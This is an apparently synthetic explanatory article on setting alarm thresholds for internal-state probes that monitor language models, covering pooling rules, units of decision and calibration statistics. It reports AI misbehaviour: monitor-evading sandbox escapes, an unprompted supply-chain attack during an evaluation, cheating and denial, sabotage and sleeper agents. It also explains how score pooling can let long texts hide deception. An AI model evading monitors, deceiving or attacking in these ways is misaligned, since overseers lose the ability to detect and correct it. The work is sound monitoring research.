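# Choosing alarm thresholds for internal-state monitors when real positives are almost never observed

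## What an internal-state monitor measures and what its threshold decides

An internal-state monitor scores a language model's activations, the numbers the model computes while it processes text. Some monitors also score the text the model writes. Researchers build these monitors to catch deception, sabotage and behaviour set off by a hidden trigger. The monitor gives each case a score, and someone has to choose an alarm threshold, the score above which the system flags a case. A flag may block an action or send a transcript to a human reviewer.

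Engineers usually choose a threshold by running the detector on labelled positive and negative cases and picking the trade-off they prefer between false alarms and missed cases. An email provider can tune a spam filter this way because it receives millions of spam messages, and most people can easily recognise them. Developers of a monitor for language-model deception have many harmless transcripts but almost no confirmed cases of deception, and nobody knows how often it happens.

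### Why developers look inside the model

Most monitoring of AI agents works on text. One language model reviews another's actions, its chain of thought (the reasoning a model writes out before it acts), or both. In its *Technical primer* (2026), the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models before release, calls a system monitorable to the degree that people can tell from its actions, outputs and other evidence what it is doing and whether it is working as intended. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, December 2026) reports AISI's test results, which show that many of the properties that make monitoring possible are weakening, some faster than AISI had anticipated.

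The following figures come from a news report, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026). Without writing out any working, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The best earlier model in the tests solved problems that would take about six minutes. AISI also had models try to break out of a simulated sandbox while a monitor watched their actions but not their reasoning. In the weakest sandbox, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 escaped without raising an alarm in 45% of its attempts, against less than 15% for earlier models. That figure excludes the runs in which the model refused, which were 64% of the total, and AISI was testing a pre-release version with its safeguards off. The monitor still caught nearly every escape that needed the most complicated actions.

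OpenAI's researchers also expect models to become harder to monitor through their chain of thought as they become more intelligent. Wang, Pachocki and colleagues (2026) reached this conclusion in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* after studying how well models reason without writing anything down and how well they control what they do write. They name activations as another place to look. This explains why developers want a second source, but it doesn't prove that activations are a better one.

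### From activations to a score

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. Each layer produces a list of numbers for every token, called activations, which the next layer takes as input. In a large model, each list contains thousands of numbers. The activations hold what the model has computed about the text so far, but nobody can interpret them by eye.

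A probe is a small classifier trained on activations, and it is the commonest internal-state monitor. Probing began as a diagnostic technique, a way to find out what information researchers could decode from a model and at which layer; *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) traces its later move into safety monitoring. The simplest version is the linear probe, which Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026), in *Telling FIBS*, describe as a logistic regression on the activations at one layer and one token. If those activations are the numbers a₁ to aₙ, the probe multiplies each by a weight and adds up the results:

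s = θ₁a₁ + θ₂a₂ + … + θₙaₙ + b

The logistic function 1 / (1 + e⁻ˢ) then maps the sum to a value between 0 and 1. Training finds weights that give high scores to the examples labelled positive and low scores to the rest.

The labelled examples often come from instructing the model to behave in a certain way. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) describes a method in which researchers feed the model a factual statement as though it were the model's own reply, once under a system prompt that asks for honesty and once under one that asks for dishonesty. The reply is the same both times, so the activations differ only because of the prompt, and the probe learns to tell from them which prompt was used. The researchers discard the last five tokens of each reply, so that a sentence about the blue whale, for example, ends before the word "largest" or "smallest". Otherwise the probe might learn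 to recognise false sentences instead of dishonest intent.

To score new text, the monitor runs the same weighted sum over the new activations. A reply has many tokens, so their scores must be combined into one. *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples* (Tyagi and Heimersheim, 2026) tried the mean, the maximum, the last token and a weighted average. Hollinsworth and colleagues often add a question to the end of the transcript, such as "Did you respond truthfully?". They fill in the answer themselves, once as "Yes." and once as "No.", and use the difference between the two probe scores, which removes any bias that the context adds to both. Their largest probe is a small transformer that uses activations from many tokens and six layers, but it still outputs a single score.

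A monitor's score between 0 and 1 looks like a probability of deception, but it depends on the mix of examples in training, so 0.5 is not automatically the right threshold. Hollinsworth and colleagues trained on 163,016 transcripts, exactly half of which contained falsehoods. Even if a score of 0.5 were perfectly calibrated on those transcripts, it would mean even odds in use only if half of all transcripts there also contained a falsehood.

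### From a score to an alarm

Suppose a developer plots the scores of many benign transcripts as a histogram. They form a hump towards the low end, with a thin tail to the right. The positives form a second hump further right, with a tail to the left that overlaps the first. A threshold anywhere in the overlap leaves some benign cases above it and some positives below. The likelihood ratio at a given score is the height of the positive curve divided by the height of the benign curve, with both scaled to the same total area. It measures how many times more probable that score is for a positive than for a benign case. A developer with millions of ordinary transcripts can draw the benign curve in fine detail, but the positive curve is largely guesswork because real positives are almost never observed.

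An invented test of 10,100 transcripts gives the standard measures:

| | Positive | Benign | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above the threshold (flagged) | 80 | 100 | 180 |
| Below the threshold (passed) | 20 | 9,900 | 9,920 |
| Total | 100 | 10,000 | 10,100 |

The false alarm rate, also called the false positive rate (FPR), is the share of benign cases that the monitor flags, here 100 of 10,000, or 1%. The detection rate, also called the true positive rate (TPR) or recall, is the share of real positives that it flags, here 80 of 100, or 80%. Precision is the share of flagged cases that are real positives, here 80 of 180, or 44%. The base rate, also called prevalence, is the share of all cases that are real positives, here 100 of 10,100, or just under 1%.

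The false alarm rate is calculated from benign cases alone, and the detection rate from positives alone. Precision depends on both, so it falls when positives become rarer, even if the other two rates stay the same. If the developer raises the threshold until the monitor flags 50 positives and 10 benign cases, the false alarm rate drops to 0.1% and precision rises to 83%, but the monitor misses half the positives.

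The ROC curve plots the detection rate against the false alarm rate, with one point for each possible threshold. Choosing a threshold means choosing a point on the curve, so engineers also call the threshold the operating point. The area under the curve, or AUROC, is the probability that a random positive scores above a random benign case. An AUROC of 50% is equivalent to guessing, and 100% is perfect separation. It does not describe performance at any particular threshold. Hollinsworth and colleagues report an AUROC of 98.7% for their best probe on SHADE-Arena, a set of sabotage scenarios for AI agents, compared with 97.7% for the strongest monitor that read only the text of the agent's actions.

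A probe can have a high AUROC and still raise more false alarms than a review team can handle. In another test by the same researchers, two specially trained models denied having the same hidden goal; one was lying and the other was telling the truth. The probe distinguished the lies from the honest denials with an AUROC of 99.5%, but at the threshold the researchers had carried over from familiar data, it caught 94% of the lies and flagged 3% of the honest denials. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (2026) distinguishes a probe result, which shows what information is accessible in the activations, from an alarm policy, which is a decision fixed in advance and judged by whether it meets operational requirements for risk and usefulness.

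### What counts as a positive

All these rates depend on labelling each case as positive or negative, and researchers use different rules to do so. Hollinsworth and colleagues train their probes on knowing falsehoods, which they define as statements that the model believes to be false. The definition does not consider intent, and it excludes statements that are true but misleading. They accept any of three grounds for saying that a model believes something. The context may contain clear evidence, such as a tool result that the model then contradicts. The model may say one thing under pressure and the opposite when researchers remove only the pressure. Or the model's training may have required it to absorb the fact. Under this definition, a knowing falsehood can even be true, if the model asserts something it wrongly believes to be false.

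Covert sabotage needs a different labeling rule, because an agent can do damage without asserting anything. In the SHADE-Arena tests, an agent has an ordinary main task and, in some runs, secret instructions to carry out a harmful or unrequested side task. A second language model marks the first step that serves the side task. Every step from that one on counts as positive, even if it returns to the main task, and earlier steps count as benign. To apply a falsehood probe to actions, the researchers ask the agent after each step whether it did anything the user had not asked for, and use the probe to score the denial.

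Sleeper agents, models that researchers train to behave well until a hidden trigger appears, are harder to classify. In *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) reserve the term "strategic deception" for systematic attempts to cause a false belief in someone else to bring about some outcome. They ask whether a sleeper agent acting on its trigger fits that description or is only carrying out a conditioned reflex, like an opossum playing dead. Transcripts of a sleeper agent acting on its trigger all count as positives if the positive class is "acted on the trigger", but possibly none do if it is "strategic deception".

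Role-play raises a similar doubt about whether an answer is dishonest. One benchmark prompt that Smith and colleagues examine casts the model as a secret service agent who has a security breach to hide from the President. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro assures the President that all is well and describes its own upright posture and steady voice. Under the benchmark's rules, this answer is dishonest, but Smith and colleagues think the model was writing fiction. They also told Gemini that it was Qwen, a different company's model. The claim was so hard to dislodge afterwards that they interpreted it as a change of belief, which would make "I am Qwen" an honest reply. The names of detectors can also confuse. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) examined eight earlier probes and found that some of those presented by their developers as deception probes had in effect been trained as lie detectors.

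Relabelling changes the measured rates even if the monitor doesn't change. Suppose 30 of the 100 positives in the table were role-play, the monitor flagged all 30, and a stricter reviewer relabels them as benign. The detection rate falls from 80% to 71%, the false alarm rate rises from 1% to 1.3%, and precision drops from 44% to 28%.

### Why confirmed positives are scarce

Models rarely deceive anyone unprompted, so Hollinsworth and colleagues built 76% of their transcripts synthetically from existing datasets, by adding follow-up questions with true or false answers. For the transcripts that models generated, they used deception games, instructions and pressure to lie, and long conversations in which the assistant had already behaved disreputably. Tyagi and Heimersheim give two possible reasons for a shortage of real cases. Training may have removed the behaviour, or the model may misbehave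 only rarely or only when it believes that nobody will catch it. A developer cannot tell which is true from the lack of confirmed cases alone.

Concealed cases are also mislabelled. Deception is easy to label when a model writes in its chain of thought that it intends to deceive, and researchers often rely on such statements. Smith and colleagues point out that this method labels all unspoken deception as benign. The supposedly harmless cases therefore include those for which a developer most needs an internal-state monitor.

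Even a documented incident may not settle what the model intended. In July 2026, during a cybersecurity evaluation at AISI, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 attempted a supply-chain attack (tampering with software that others rely on) against real people unconnected to the task. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) had to reconstruct the model's beliefs from simulated replications. The model frequently reasoned, with invalid justifications, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when the researchers asked it directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. A reviewer labelling harmful actions would call this a positive without hesitation, but one labelling knowing deception would find the decision much harder.

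More common kinds of misbehaviour are easier to observe. Constantin (2026), in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*, reported that all five frontier models AISI tested on cybersecurity tasks cheated, and most would not admit it when asked. Developers can also collect and label many false reports of success, because they can check the logs when a model claims to have passed tests it never ran. Some of these examples are knowing falsehoods by the definition above. But a detection rate measured on them applies to careless or habitual dishonesty, and Smith and colleagues expect models to produce such simpler kinds of deception through separate, purpose-built mechanisms. It is not known whether the rate also holds for sabotage that a model takes care to hide.

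The shortage of real positives hampers measurement more than training. Tyagi and Heimersheim trained probes on one to ten positives and found that adding many benign examples raised the average AUROC by about 0.05 over balanced training, on both spam and dishonest answers. They could measure this improvement because they had a separate test set in which half the cases were positive, which a developer with four confirmed cases of sabotage does not have.

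### An invented deployment

Suppose that a company runs an AI agent that produces one million transcripts a day, and that an internal-state monitor scores each one. Suppose also that ten of the million are real positives, in which the agent deceives its users or sabotages their work and conceals it. Routine false reports of success do not count. The person who sets the threshold does not know how many real positives there are or which transcripts they are. A review budget is the number of cases that people or costly models can examine in a given time, and here it is the 1,000 transcripts a day that the company's staff can read.

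## Tokens, steps or whole transcripts: the unit to which a threshold applies

The company in the invented deployment has staff to read 1,000 transcripts a day, so the false alarm rate that matters to it is the share of benign transcripts the monitor flags. But a probe scores every token, and an agent's transcript may contain dozens of steps with hundreds of tokens each. A developer can choose a threshold that flags 1% of benign tokens, 1% of benign steps or 1% of benign transcripts. These thresholds differ, sometimes by a lot, and researchers have confused them in published work.

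The unit of decision is whatever the system flags or passes as a whole. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* defines it as the task, request or trajectory (an agent's full sequence of steps) on which an alarm uses up budget. If an alarm blocks a tool call, the unit is the step, because each false alarm blocks one legitimate call. If an alarm sends a transcript to a reader, the unit is the transcript, because the reader goes through it once however many steps set off the alarm. The unit can be larger than a transcript, as when a developer pools evidence from many transcripts to judge a single model.

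### Turning token scores into one score

Suppose a transcript has n tokens and the probe gives them the scores s(1), s(2), …, s(n). A pooling rule combines these into a single score S, and four such rules are common.

Mean: S = [s(1) + s(2) + … + s(n)] / n

Maximum: S = the largest of s(1), …, s(n)

Exponential moving average: e(t) = α·s(t) + (1 − α)·e(t−1), starting from e(0) = 0, and S = the largest e(t)

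Maximum over rolling windows: m(t) = [s(t−w+1) + … + s(t)] / w, and S = the largest m(t)

The moving average gives the newest token a weight of α and progressively less weight to older ones. With α = 0.5, the last three tokens, newest first, have weights of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. The rolling window gives equal weight to the last w tokens and none to the rest.

An invented example shows how the rules differ. Ordinary tokens score 0.1, and a lie is 20 consecutive tokens that each score 0.9. The last column is for a harmless text in which a single token scores 0.9.

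| Pooling rule | Lie within 200 tokens | Same lie within 20,000 tokens | Harmless 200 tokens, one stray |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.18 | 0.101 | 0.104 |
| Maximum | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Moving average, α = 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| Rolling window, w = 10 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.18 |

The mean works on the short text, but in the long one it averages the lie with so many other tokens that the harmless text scores higher. Any threshold on the mean low enough to flag that lie would also flag the harmless text. The maximum is high when the text contains the lie, whatever the text's length, but one stray token can raise it just as much. The other two rules are compromises that give a high score only when several suspicious tokens occur close together, anywhere in the text.

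Cunningham, Peng and colleagues, in *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, encountered the dilution problem when they built probes to detect prompts that seek help with biological weapons. They trained a probe on mean activations and then, without retraining it, scored new prompts with the moving average. With mean pooling, the probe did worse than the smallest separate classifier they tested, which needed about 0.6% of the main model's computation. With the moving average, its performance fell between that of classifiers that needed about 2% and about 9%. They also tried a probe that needs no pooling rule because it reads a single token at the end of a question appended to the prompt. It performed about as well as the moving average but needed more computation.

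Every rule that takes a maximum is more likely to raise a false alarm on longer text, because each extra token is another chance for a harmless text to produce a high score. Suppose that one benign token in a million scores above the threshold and that tokens are independent. Under the maximum rule, the chance of a false alarm is then 0.1% for a text of 1,000 tokens and 59% for a text of 900,000 tokens. The moving average and the rolling window make false alarms rarer, but their false alarm rates also rise with length.

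### A threshold set on tokens and applied to replies

Whatever the pooling rule, the developer has to calibrate the threshold on pooled scores, because the monitor will compare pooled scores with it. A well-known result in deception detection depended on a threshold that was not calibrated on pooled scores.

In *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes* (2025), Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai, Heimersheim and Hobbhahn trained a linear probe on activations from pairs of honest and deceptive prompts. They reported that it caught at least 96% of deceptive replies at a 1% false alarm rate. They described scoring each reply by averaging its token scores. To set the threshold, a developer computes this average for each reply in a benign calibration set and picks the value that 1% of the replies exceed.

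Cooney, Africa and Irving at AISI re-implemented the method in *Did you lie?* (June 2026). They report that they could reproduce the published performance only by copying an apparent discrepancy between the released code and the original paper. The code pooled the tokens from all the benign replies and took the 99th percentile of the individual token scores. When they instead calibrated the threshold on reply scores, as the original paper describes, detection on a set of role-played deceptions fell from 96% to 73.2%.

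It is surprising that correcting the threshold lowered the detection rate. Averages vary less than the numbers that go into them, so the 99th percentile of token scores would normally be higher than the 99th percentile of reply means. The faulty threshold would then be too strict, and correcting it would raise the detection rate. Since detection fell, the faulty threshold must have been too low and flagged more than 1% of the benign replies.

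Differences in length can produce this effect. Suppose a benign calibration set holds 980 long replies of 500 tokens each, with token scores spread evenly between 0 and 0.2, and 20 short replies of ten tokens each, with mean scores from 0.4 to 0.8. The short replies supply only 200 of the 490,200 tokens, so a threshold set at the 99th percentile of token scores lies just under 0.2. When that threshold is applied to reply means, the long replies pass, with means near 0.1, but all 20 short ones are flagged. That is 2% of replies, twice the intended rate. To flag only ten replies, the developer must raise the threshold to about 0.6, and the monitor then misses every deceptive reply that scores between 0.2 and 0.6. The real calibration set may have gone wrong in some other way.

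The correction is convincing because the re-implementation matched the published figure when it included the discrepancy and fell well short when it didn't. The correction affects only the threshold, so the probe ranks honest and deceptive replies as well as before and its AUROC is unchanged. But 73.2% isn't dependable either, because, as Cooney and colleagues point out, the original paper warned that threshold selection was highly unstable in practice and that a small change, such as reading a different layer, could shift the detection rate a great deal. Cooney and colleagues thank Chughtai, among others, for discussions and feedback, but that doesn't show whether the original authors accept the correction.

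Researchers sometimes mix units on purpose. The developers of AgentDecept, which concerns deception by AI agents, calibrate per turn and measure per trajectory.

### Long prompts at Google DeepMind

A threshold calibrated on correctly pooled scores can still fail when the texts in use are longer than those in the calibration set. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, from Google DeepMind, measured this with probes for detecting requests for help with cyberattacks. The researchers chose all the thresholds on short prompts. The long benign prompts averaged more than 900,000 tokens, close to Gemini's input limit, and consisted of ordinary coding requests surrounded by whole code repositories on related subjects. The long attacks had a similar structure, with the harmful request before the code, after it, or just before the last repository.

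Some of the probes have several "heads", each with its own learned weights and so its own token scores. An attention probe also learns how much weight to give each token in the average.

| Probe and pooling rule | Short benign prompts flagged | Long benign prompts flagged | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, mean | 1.05% | 0.5% | 13.69% | 99.13% |
| Attention, weighted mean over the whole prompt | 0.3% | 0.0% | 9.98% | 87.88% |
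| Linear, moving average | 1.01% | 13.55% | 11.37% | 1.73% |
| Trained with attention, maximum for each head | 1.88% | 43.97% | 8.35% | 0.0% |
| Trained with the maximum, 20 heads | 1.12% | 82.14% | 9.51% | 0.0% |
| Attention within rolling windows of ten tokens | 0.7% | 1.23% | 8.58% | 3.03% |

The probes perform similarly on short prompts. On long prompts, the two that average over the whole text miss nearly every attack, while three of the four that take a maximum catch nearly every attack but also flag between 14% and 82% of harmless prompts. Testing only on short prompts would not have revealed either problem.

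The averaging probes also have the lowest false alarm rates on long prompts, 0.5% and 0.0%. A company that tracked only false alarms, the only errors it can easily observe, would conclude that these two probes were working best.

The researchers found two remedies. Training an attention probe on long prompts cut its errors to 1.17% of long benign prompts flagged and 1.34% of long attacks missed, but training cost 22 times as much. The rolling-window probe in the last row did almost as well without any long prompts in its training data. A developer could also keep the moving-average probe and recalibrate its threshold on long benign prompts. That would bring the false alarm rate back to the target, but these figures don't show how many attacks the higher threshold would miss.

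The long prompts were also full of code, so some of the extra false alarms may come from the code rather than the length. The probes detected malicious requests from users, not deception by the model, so their error rates may not carry over to a deception monitor. But the dilution and the extra chances of a false alarm come from the pooling rules and would affect any probe that uses them.

### False alarms over many steps

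Many agent monitors score each step separately and flag the transcript as soon as one step crosses the threshold. This amounts to taking a maximum over steps, and false alarms build up in the same way. If each benign step has a probability p of a false alarm and the n steps are independent, the probability that none of them sets off an alarm is (1 − p)ⁿ. The probability of at least one false alarm is therefore

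1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If a monitor has a 1% false alarm rate per step and false alarms are independent across steps, the chance of flagging a harmless 60-step transcript at least once is 1 − 0.99⁶⁰, or about 45%. If all of the company's one million daily transcripts had 60 steps, the monitor would flag about 453,000 harmless ones a day, but the staff can read only 1,000. Limiting false alarms to 1,000 transcripts a day would require a false alarm rate per step of about one in 60,000.

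Transcripts vary in length, and a fixed per-step threshold flags long ones more often. If each step of a benign transcript has an independent 1% chance of being flagged, a transcript of ten steps has a 10% chance of at least one flag and one of 300 steps has a 95% chance. The review queue would fill up with long tasks, whatever the agent did in them.

The build-up of false alarms across steps also inflates the measured detection rate. Suppose a monitor scores sabotage no higher than ordinary work. With a false alarm rate of 1% per step, chance alarms would still flag 45% of the transcripts that contain sabotage, and a test that counts each of these as a success would report a detection rate of 45%. A developer can expose such a monitor by also measuring the false alarm rate on whole transcripts, or by checking whether the alarm came at the step where the sabotage happened.

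Steps in a real transcript are not independent. They share a task, a system prompt and often a subject, so a transcript about penetration testing may look suspicious from beginning to end. Suppose that 2% of benign transcripts are of this kind, that half the steps in each set off an alarm, and that the other 98% of transcripts never do. The false alarm rate per step is again 1%, but the rate per transcript is only 2%. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* gives the limits that hold under any form of dependence:

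p ≤ false alarm rate per transcript ≤ the smaller of 1 and n·p

The share of harmless transcripts with at least one alarm is lowest when all the alarms fall in the same few transcripts and highest when no transcript has more than one. If each transcript has 60 steps and each step has a 1% false-alarm rate, that share can be anywhere from 1% to 60%. The company would have to review between 10,000 and 600,000 harmless transcripts a day, and more data on individual steps would not narrow that range.

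### Calibrating on whole transcripts

The developer can avoid the problem by measuring the false alarm rate on whole transcripts. To do this, the developer runs the complete monitor on each transcript in a benign calibration set, exactly as it will run in use, and keeps only the highest step score from each, since that score determines whether the transcript would raise an alarm at a given threshold. The developer then sets the threshold so that the desired share of these scores lies above it. For a false alarm rate of 0.1% and 100,000 benign transcripts, 100 of them should score above the threshold. This method needs no assumption about dependence between steps, because each transcript's highest score already reflects it.

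Calibrating the threshold on whole transcripts gives a smaller sample. At 60 steps each, 100,000 transcripts contain six million steps but count as only 100,000 cases. The calibration set must also have the same mix of lengths as the transcripts in deployment, or the long-prompt failure will recur.

A monitor that runs while the agent is still working can't use the highest score of the finished transcript, and the number of remaining steps is unknown. *E-valuator* (2025) therefore treats each trajectory as one statistical test that gathers evidence step by step. It defines a false alarm as the rejection of a trajectory that would have succeeded at its task. It uses calibration trajectories to set the threshold so that, with high probability, the chance that a successful trajectory's score ever crosses it stays below a chosen limit, however many actions the agent takes.

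Choosing the right unit doesn't guarantee the intended false alarm rate. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* includes an experiment on AgentDojo, a benchmark that tests whether text planted in a tool's output can hijack an agent. Each unit was a security case with ten separate attempts by the agent, and an alarm on any safe attempt counted as a false alarm for the case. Thresholds calibrated on whole cases to give a 10% false alarm rate gave 18.7% and 20.0% on the test cases for the two main monitors. Calibrating on the whole unit accounts for the repeated chances of a false alarm within it, but the calibration cases must still resemble the later ones.

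### When an alarm changes what the monitor sees next

Some monitors score each case partly by what happened in earlier ones, so one alarm affects later scores. *ConfGuard* (Arunkumar, Gangadharan and Senthilkumar, 2026) measured the consequences on a monitor for AI agents that schedule machine maintenance. The monitor checks predictions of an engine's remaining life, not activations, and each prediction is based on a window of 30 operating cycles of sensor readings. Remaining life can't rise, and it can't fall by more than one cycle per operating cycle, so the monitor compares each new prediction with the last few it accepted for the same engine and passes the case to a person if the new one doesn't fit.

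The monitor does not add rejected predictions to its memory. If the predictions for a healthy engine really have shifted, it keeps comparing new ones with an outdated history and may reject many in a row. Neighbouring windows also share 29 of their 30 cycles, so they are far from independent.

The researchers aimed to escalate at most 5% of benign windows. They first calibrated per window, using the score that 5% of windows from separate healthy data exceeded and treating every window as accepted by the monitor. They then calibrated on whole trajectories by running the monitor on each engine's full record with its rejections in effect, measuring the share of windows it escalated, and raising the thresholds until the average share met the target. They chose the adjustment on half of the 100 test engines and applied it to the other half.

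| Predictions in memory | Benign windows escalated, per-window calibration | Benign windows escalated, trajectory calibration |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 14.0% | 3.4% |
| 10 | 7.7% | 3.0% |
| 30 | 2.7% | 2.7% |

With a memory of five predictions, the per-window threshold produced nearly three times as many false alarms as intended, and the worst-affected tenth of engines lost at least about a third of their windows. Calibrating on trajectories raised the thresholds by 40% to 44%, which brought the false-alarm rate under 5%. With a memory of 30 predictions, the per-window threshold already met the target and calibrating on trajectories changed nothing, so calibrating on the wrong unit doesn't always do harm.

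The method needs few trajectories. Arunkumar and colleagues require that (L₁ + L₂ + … + Lₘ + 1) / (m + 1) be no more than 5%, where Lᵢ is the share of windows escalated in the i-th of m calibration trajectories. The added 1 allows for a new trajectory in which every window is escalated, so m must be at least 19 even if the monitor escalated nothing in calibration. Higher thresholds let more attacks through. In simulated fleets of engines run until they failed, trajectory calibration cut false escalations from 9.8% to 3.3% of windows, but the share of healthy windows in which a hidden attacker could trigger needless maintenance rose from 7.6% to 12.3%.

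The 5% target limits the average share of an engine's windows that raise false alarms, not the chance that an engine has any false alarm. The 100 engines had 10,196 windows in total, so an escalation rate of 3.0% still means about three false alarms per engine. The company with 1,000 reader slots a day needs to limit the chance that a transcript has any false alarm, because a single alarm puts the transcript in the queue.

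Feedback of this sort is likely with any monitor that intervenes. If an alarm blocks an agent's tool call, the agent will try something else, and the later steps will differ from those in a transcript recorded with blocking switched off. A developer who calibrates on such recordings is measuring the false alarm rate without blocking, which may differ from the rate in deployment.

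## Setting the threshold from benign cases alone

Once a developer has chosen the unit of decision, they can set a threshold with a known false alarm rate from benign cases alone. Suppose the company in the invented deployment allows its monitor to flag at most 0.1% of benign transcripts, or about 1,000 a day.

### The basic procedure

1. Finish the monitor. The developer trains the probe and chooses the layer and the pooling rule before calibration begins.
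2. Collect benign transcripts that played no part in that work and that resemble the ones the monitor will score in use.
3. Score each transcript and set the threshold at a high quantile of the scores, such as roughly the 100th highest of 100,000 for a target of 0.1%.
4. Run the monitor on fresh benign transcripts and count the alarms.

The calibration transcripts have to be new because a probe tends to score the benign examples it was trained on lower than other benign text, so a threshold set on them would be too low. The final test catches mistakes such as the one Cooney and colleagues found, where the code took the quantile over tokens instead of replies. If the developer moves the threshold after a bad result, the test transcripts have become calibration data, and the next test needs new ones. Passing a small test is weak evidence of a low false-alarm rate, because if the true rate were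 1%, 300 benign transcripts would still raise no alarms about 5% of the time.

### Capping one error and minimising the other

This procedure applies the Neyman–Pearson approach, in which the developer caps the false alarm rate at α and then looks for the rule that misses the fewest positives without exceeding that cap. If the developer knew the distributions of both benign cases and positives, the best rule would be to flag every case whose likelihood ratio was above some cutoff.

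Once a monitor is finished, the developer only has to choose its threshold. Lowering the threshold can never reduce the number of positives caught, so the best choice is the lowest threshold that keeps false alarms within the cap, which the developer can find without any positives. The developer can't choose between two monitors this way, because a monitor that gave every transcript a random score could meet a 0.1% cap while catching only 0.1% of the positives.

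A developer could instead cap the share of positives missed, which seems more natural when a miss is the worse error. *Neyman-Pearson (NP) Classification Algorithms and NP Receiver Operating Characteristics (NP-ROC)* (Tong, Feng and Li, 2016) does this in an example that forecasts state-led mass killings, where only 60 of 6,365 observations are positive. But the method needs at least 59 positives held out from training to guarantee a miss rate of 5% or less with 95% confidence. The company has no confirmed positives, so it can cap only the false alarm rate.

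### How far the true rate can stray

A threshold that flags 0.1% of the calibration transcripts won't flag exactly 0.1% of future ones. Tong and colleagues showed this by drawing 1,000 simulated datasets, each with 1,000 cases, half of which were benign. For each dataset, they chose the lowest threshold that flagged no more than 5% of its benign cases. About half of these thresholds had an actual false alarm rate above 5%. Cross-validation, in which they averaged the error over five parts of the data, did no better.

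The size of the error follows an exact formula. For any benign transcript, consider the share of all benign transcripts that would score higher. If the transcript is a random one and ties are impossible, this share is equally likely to be any number between 0 and 1. A calibration set of n transcripts therefore amounts to n random numbers between 0 and 1, and the k-th highest score corresponds to the k-th smallest number. If the threshold is the k-th highest score, the true false alarm rate follows the distribution

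Beta(k, n + 1 − k)

If the threshold is set at the kth highest of n benign scores, the false-alarm rate averages k / (n + 1) and typically differs from that average by a fraction of about 1/√k. For the 100th highest of 100,000 scores, the average is 0.1%, and 95% of the distribution lies between 0.081% and 0.121%. For a company that monitors a million benign cases a day, that range corresponds to between 810 and 1,210 false alarms a day.

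A developer who wants a cap and not just an average has to aim lower. The true rate exceeds α only if fewer than k of the n calibration transcripts fall in the top α of all benign scores. The probability of this is

P(true rate > α) = the sum, for j from 0 to k − 1, of C(n, j) · αʲ · (1 − α)ⁿ⁻ʲ

where C(n, j) is the number of ways to choose j transcripts from n. Tong and colleagues turn the formula into an algorithm that works with any classifier that gives scores: choose the lowest threshold for which this probability is no more than a tolerance δ, such as 5%.

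The strictest threshold the method can offer is the highest calibration score. With k = 1 the sum is just (1 − α)ⁿ, so for 95% confidence the developer needs

n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − α)

The minimum number of benign cases is 299 for a false alarm rate of 1%, 2,995 for 0.1% and 29,956 for 0.01%. Larger sets allow a better threshold. The next table gives the threshold that keeps the rate below 0.1% with 95% confidence.

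| Benign transcripts | Threshold | Average true false alarm rate | Average false alarms a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,995 | Highest score | 0.033% | 334 |
| 10,000 | 5th highest | 0.050% | 500 |
| 100,000 | 84th highest | 0.084% | 840 |
| 1,000,000 | 948th highest | 0.095% | 948 |

With only 2,995 transcripts, the company would on average have only a third of the false alarms it had allowed itself, and it would miss positives that a lower threshold would have caught. The 95% confidence refers to the procedure, so about one in twenty companies that followed it would end up with a false alarm rate above 0.1%, and their thresholds would stay too low until someone recalibrated them.

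### Conformal p-values

Conformal prediction reaches nearly the same rule from another direction. Instead of fixing a threshold first, it gives each new case a p-value, which depends on how the case ranks among the calibration cases. Bates, Candès and colleagues (2021), in *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values*, study the version for detecting outliers. With high scores as the suspicious ones, the formula is

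p = (1 + number of calibration cases that score at least as high) / (n + 1)

If four of 9,999 benign transcripts score at least as high as a new one, its p-value is 5 / 10,000, or 0.05%. The monitor raises an alarm when p is no greater than α. The chance that the transcript is benign also depends on the base rate, so a p-value of 0.05% does not mean that this chance is 0.05%. With n benign transcripts, the smallest possible p-value is 1 / (n + 1), so a monitor calibrated on 500 transcripts and set to α = 0.1% would never raise an alarm.

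The method assumes that the new benign case and the calibration cases are exchangeable, meaning that they were equally likely to arrive in any order. The new case is then equally likely to take any of the n + 1 places in the ranking, so the chance of a false alarm is at most α for any monitor and any distribution of scores.

That guarantee is an average over all the calibration sets a developer might have drawn. Bates and colleagues point out that a company with a single expensive dataset may want a guarantee for that dataset. The Beta distribution provides one if the threshold is fixed in advance. Bates and colleagues also construct larger p-values that are valid for every threshold at once, so the developer can choose the threshold later. With 1,000 calibration cases and 90% confidence, one version of their correction raises a p-value of 0.025 to about 0.038.

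The p-values of different transcripts share a calibration set, so they tend to be wrong in the same direction. This is a problem for a developer who pools evidence from many transcripts to judge one model. Fisher's method, a standard way of combining p-values, assumes they are independent. Bates and colleagues calculate that, with three times as many test cases as calibration cases, a combined test designed for a 5% false alarm rate has a rate of 20.5%. As the number of test cases per calibration case grows, the rate approaches 50%.

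Exchangeability is enough for the average guarantee, but the Beta distribution and the sample sizes derived from it also require independent cases. Agent transcripts are often not independent. If 100,000 transcripts come from 200 customers who each run the same few jobs, many are near-copies, and the true false alarm rate can be much further from the target than the formula indicates. A developer can reduce the problem by sampling across many customers and weeks, or by keeping all of each customer's transcripts in either the calibration set or the test set.

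### Thresholds beyond the sample

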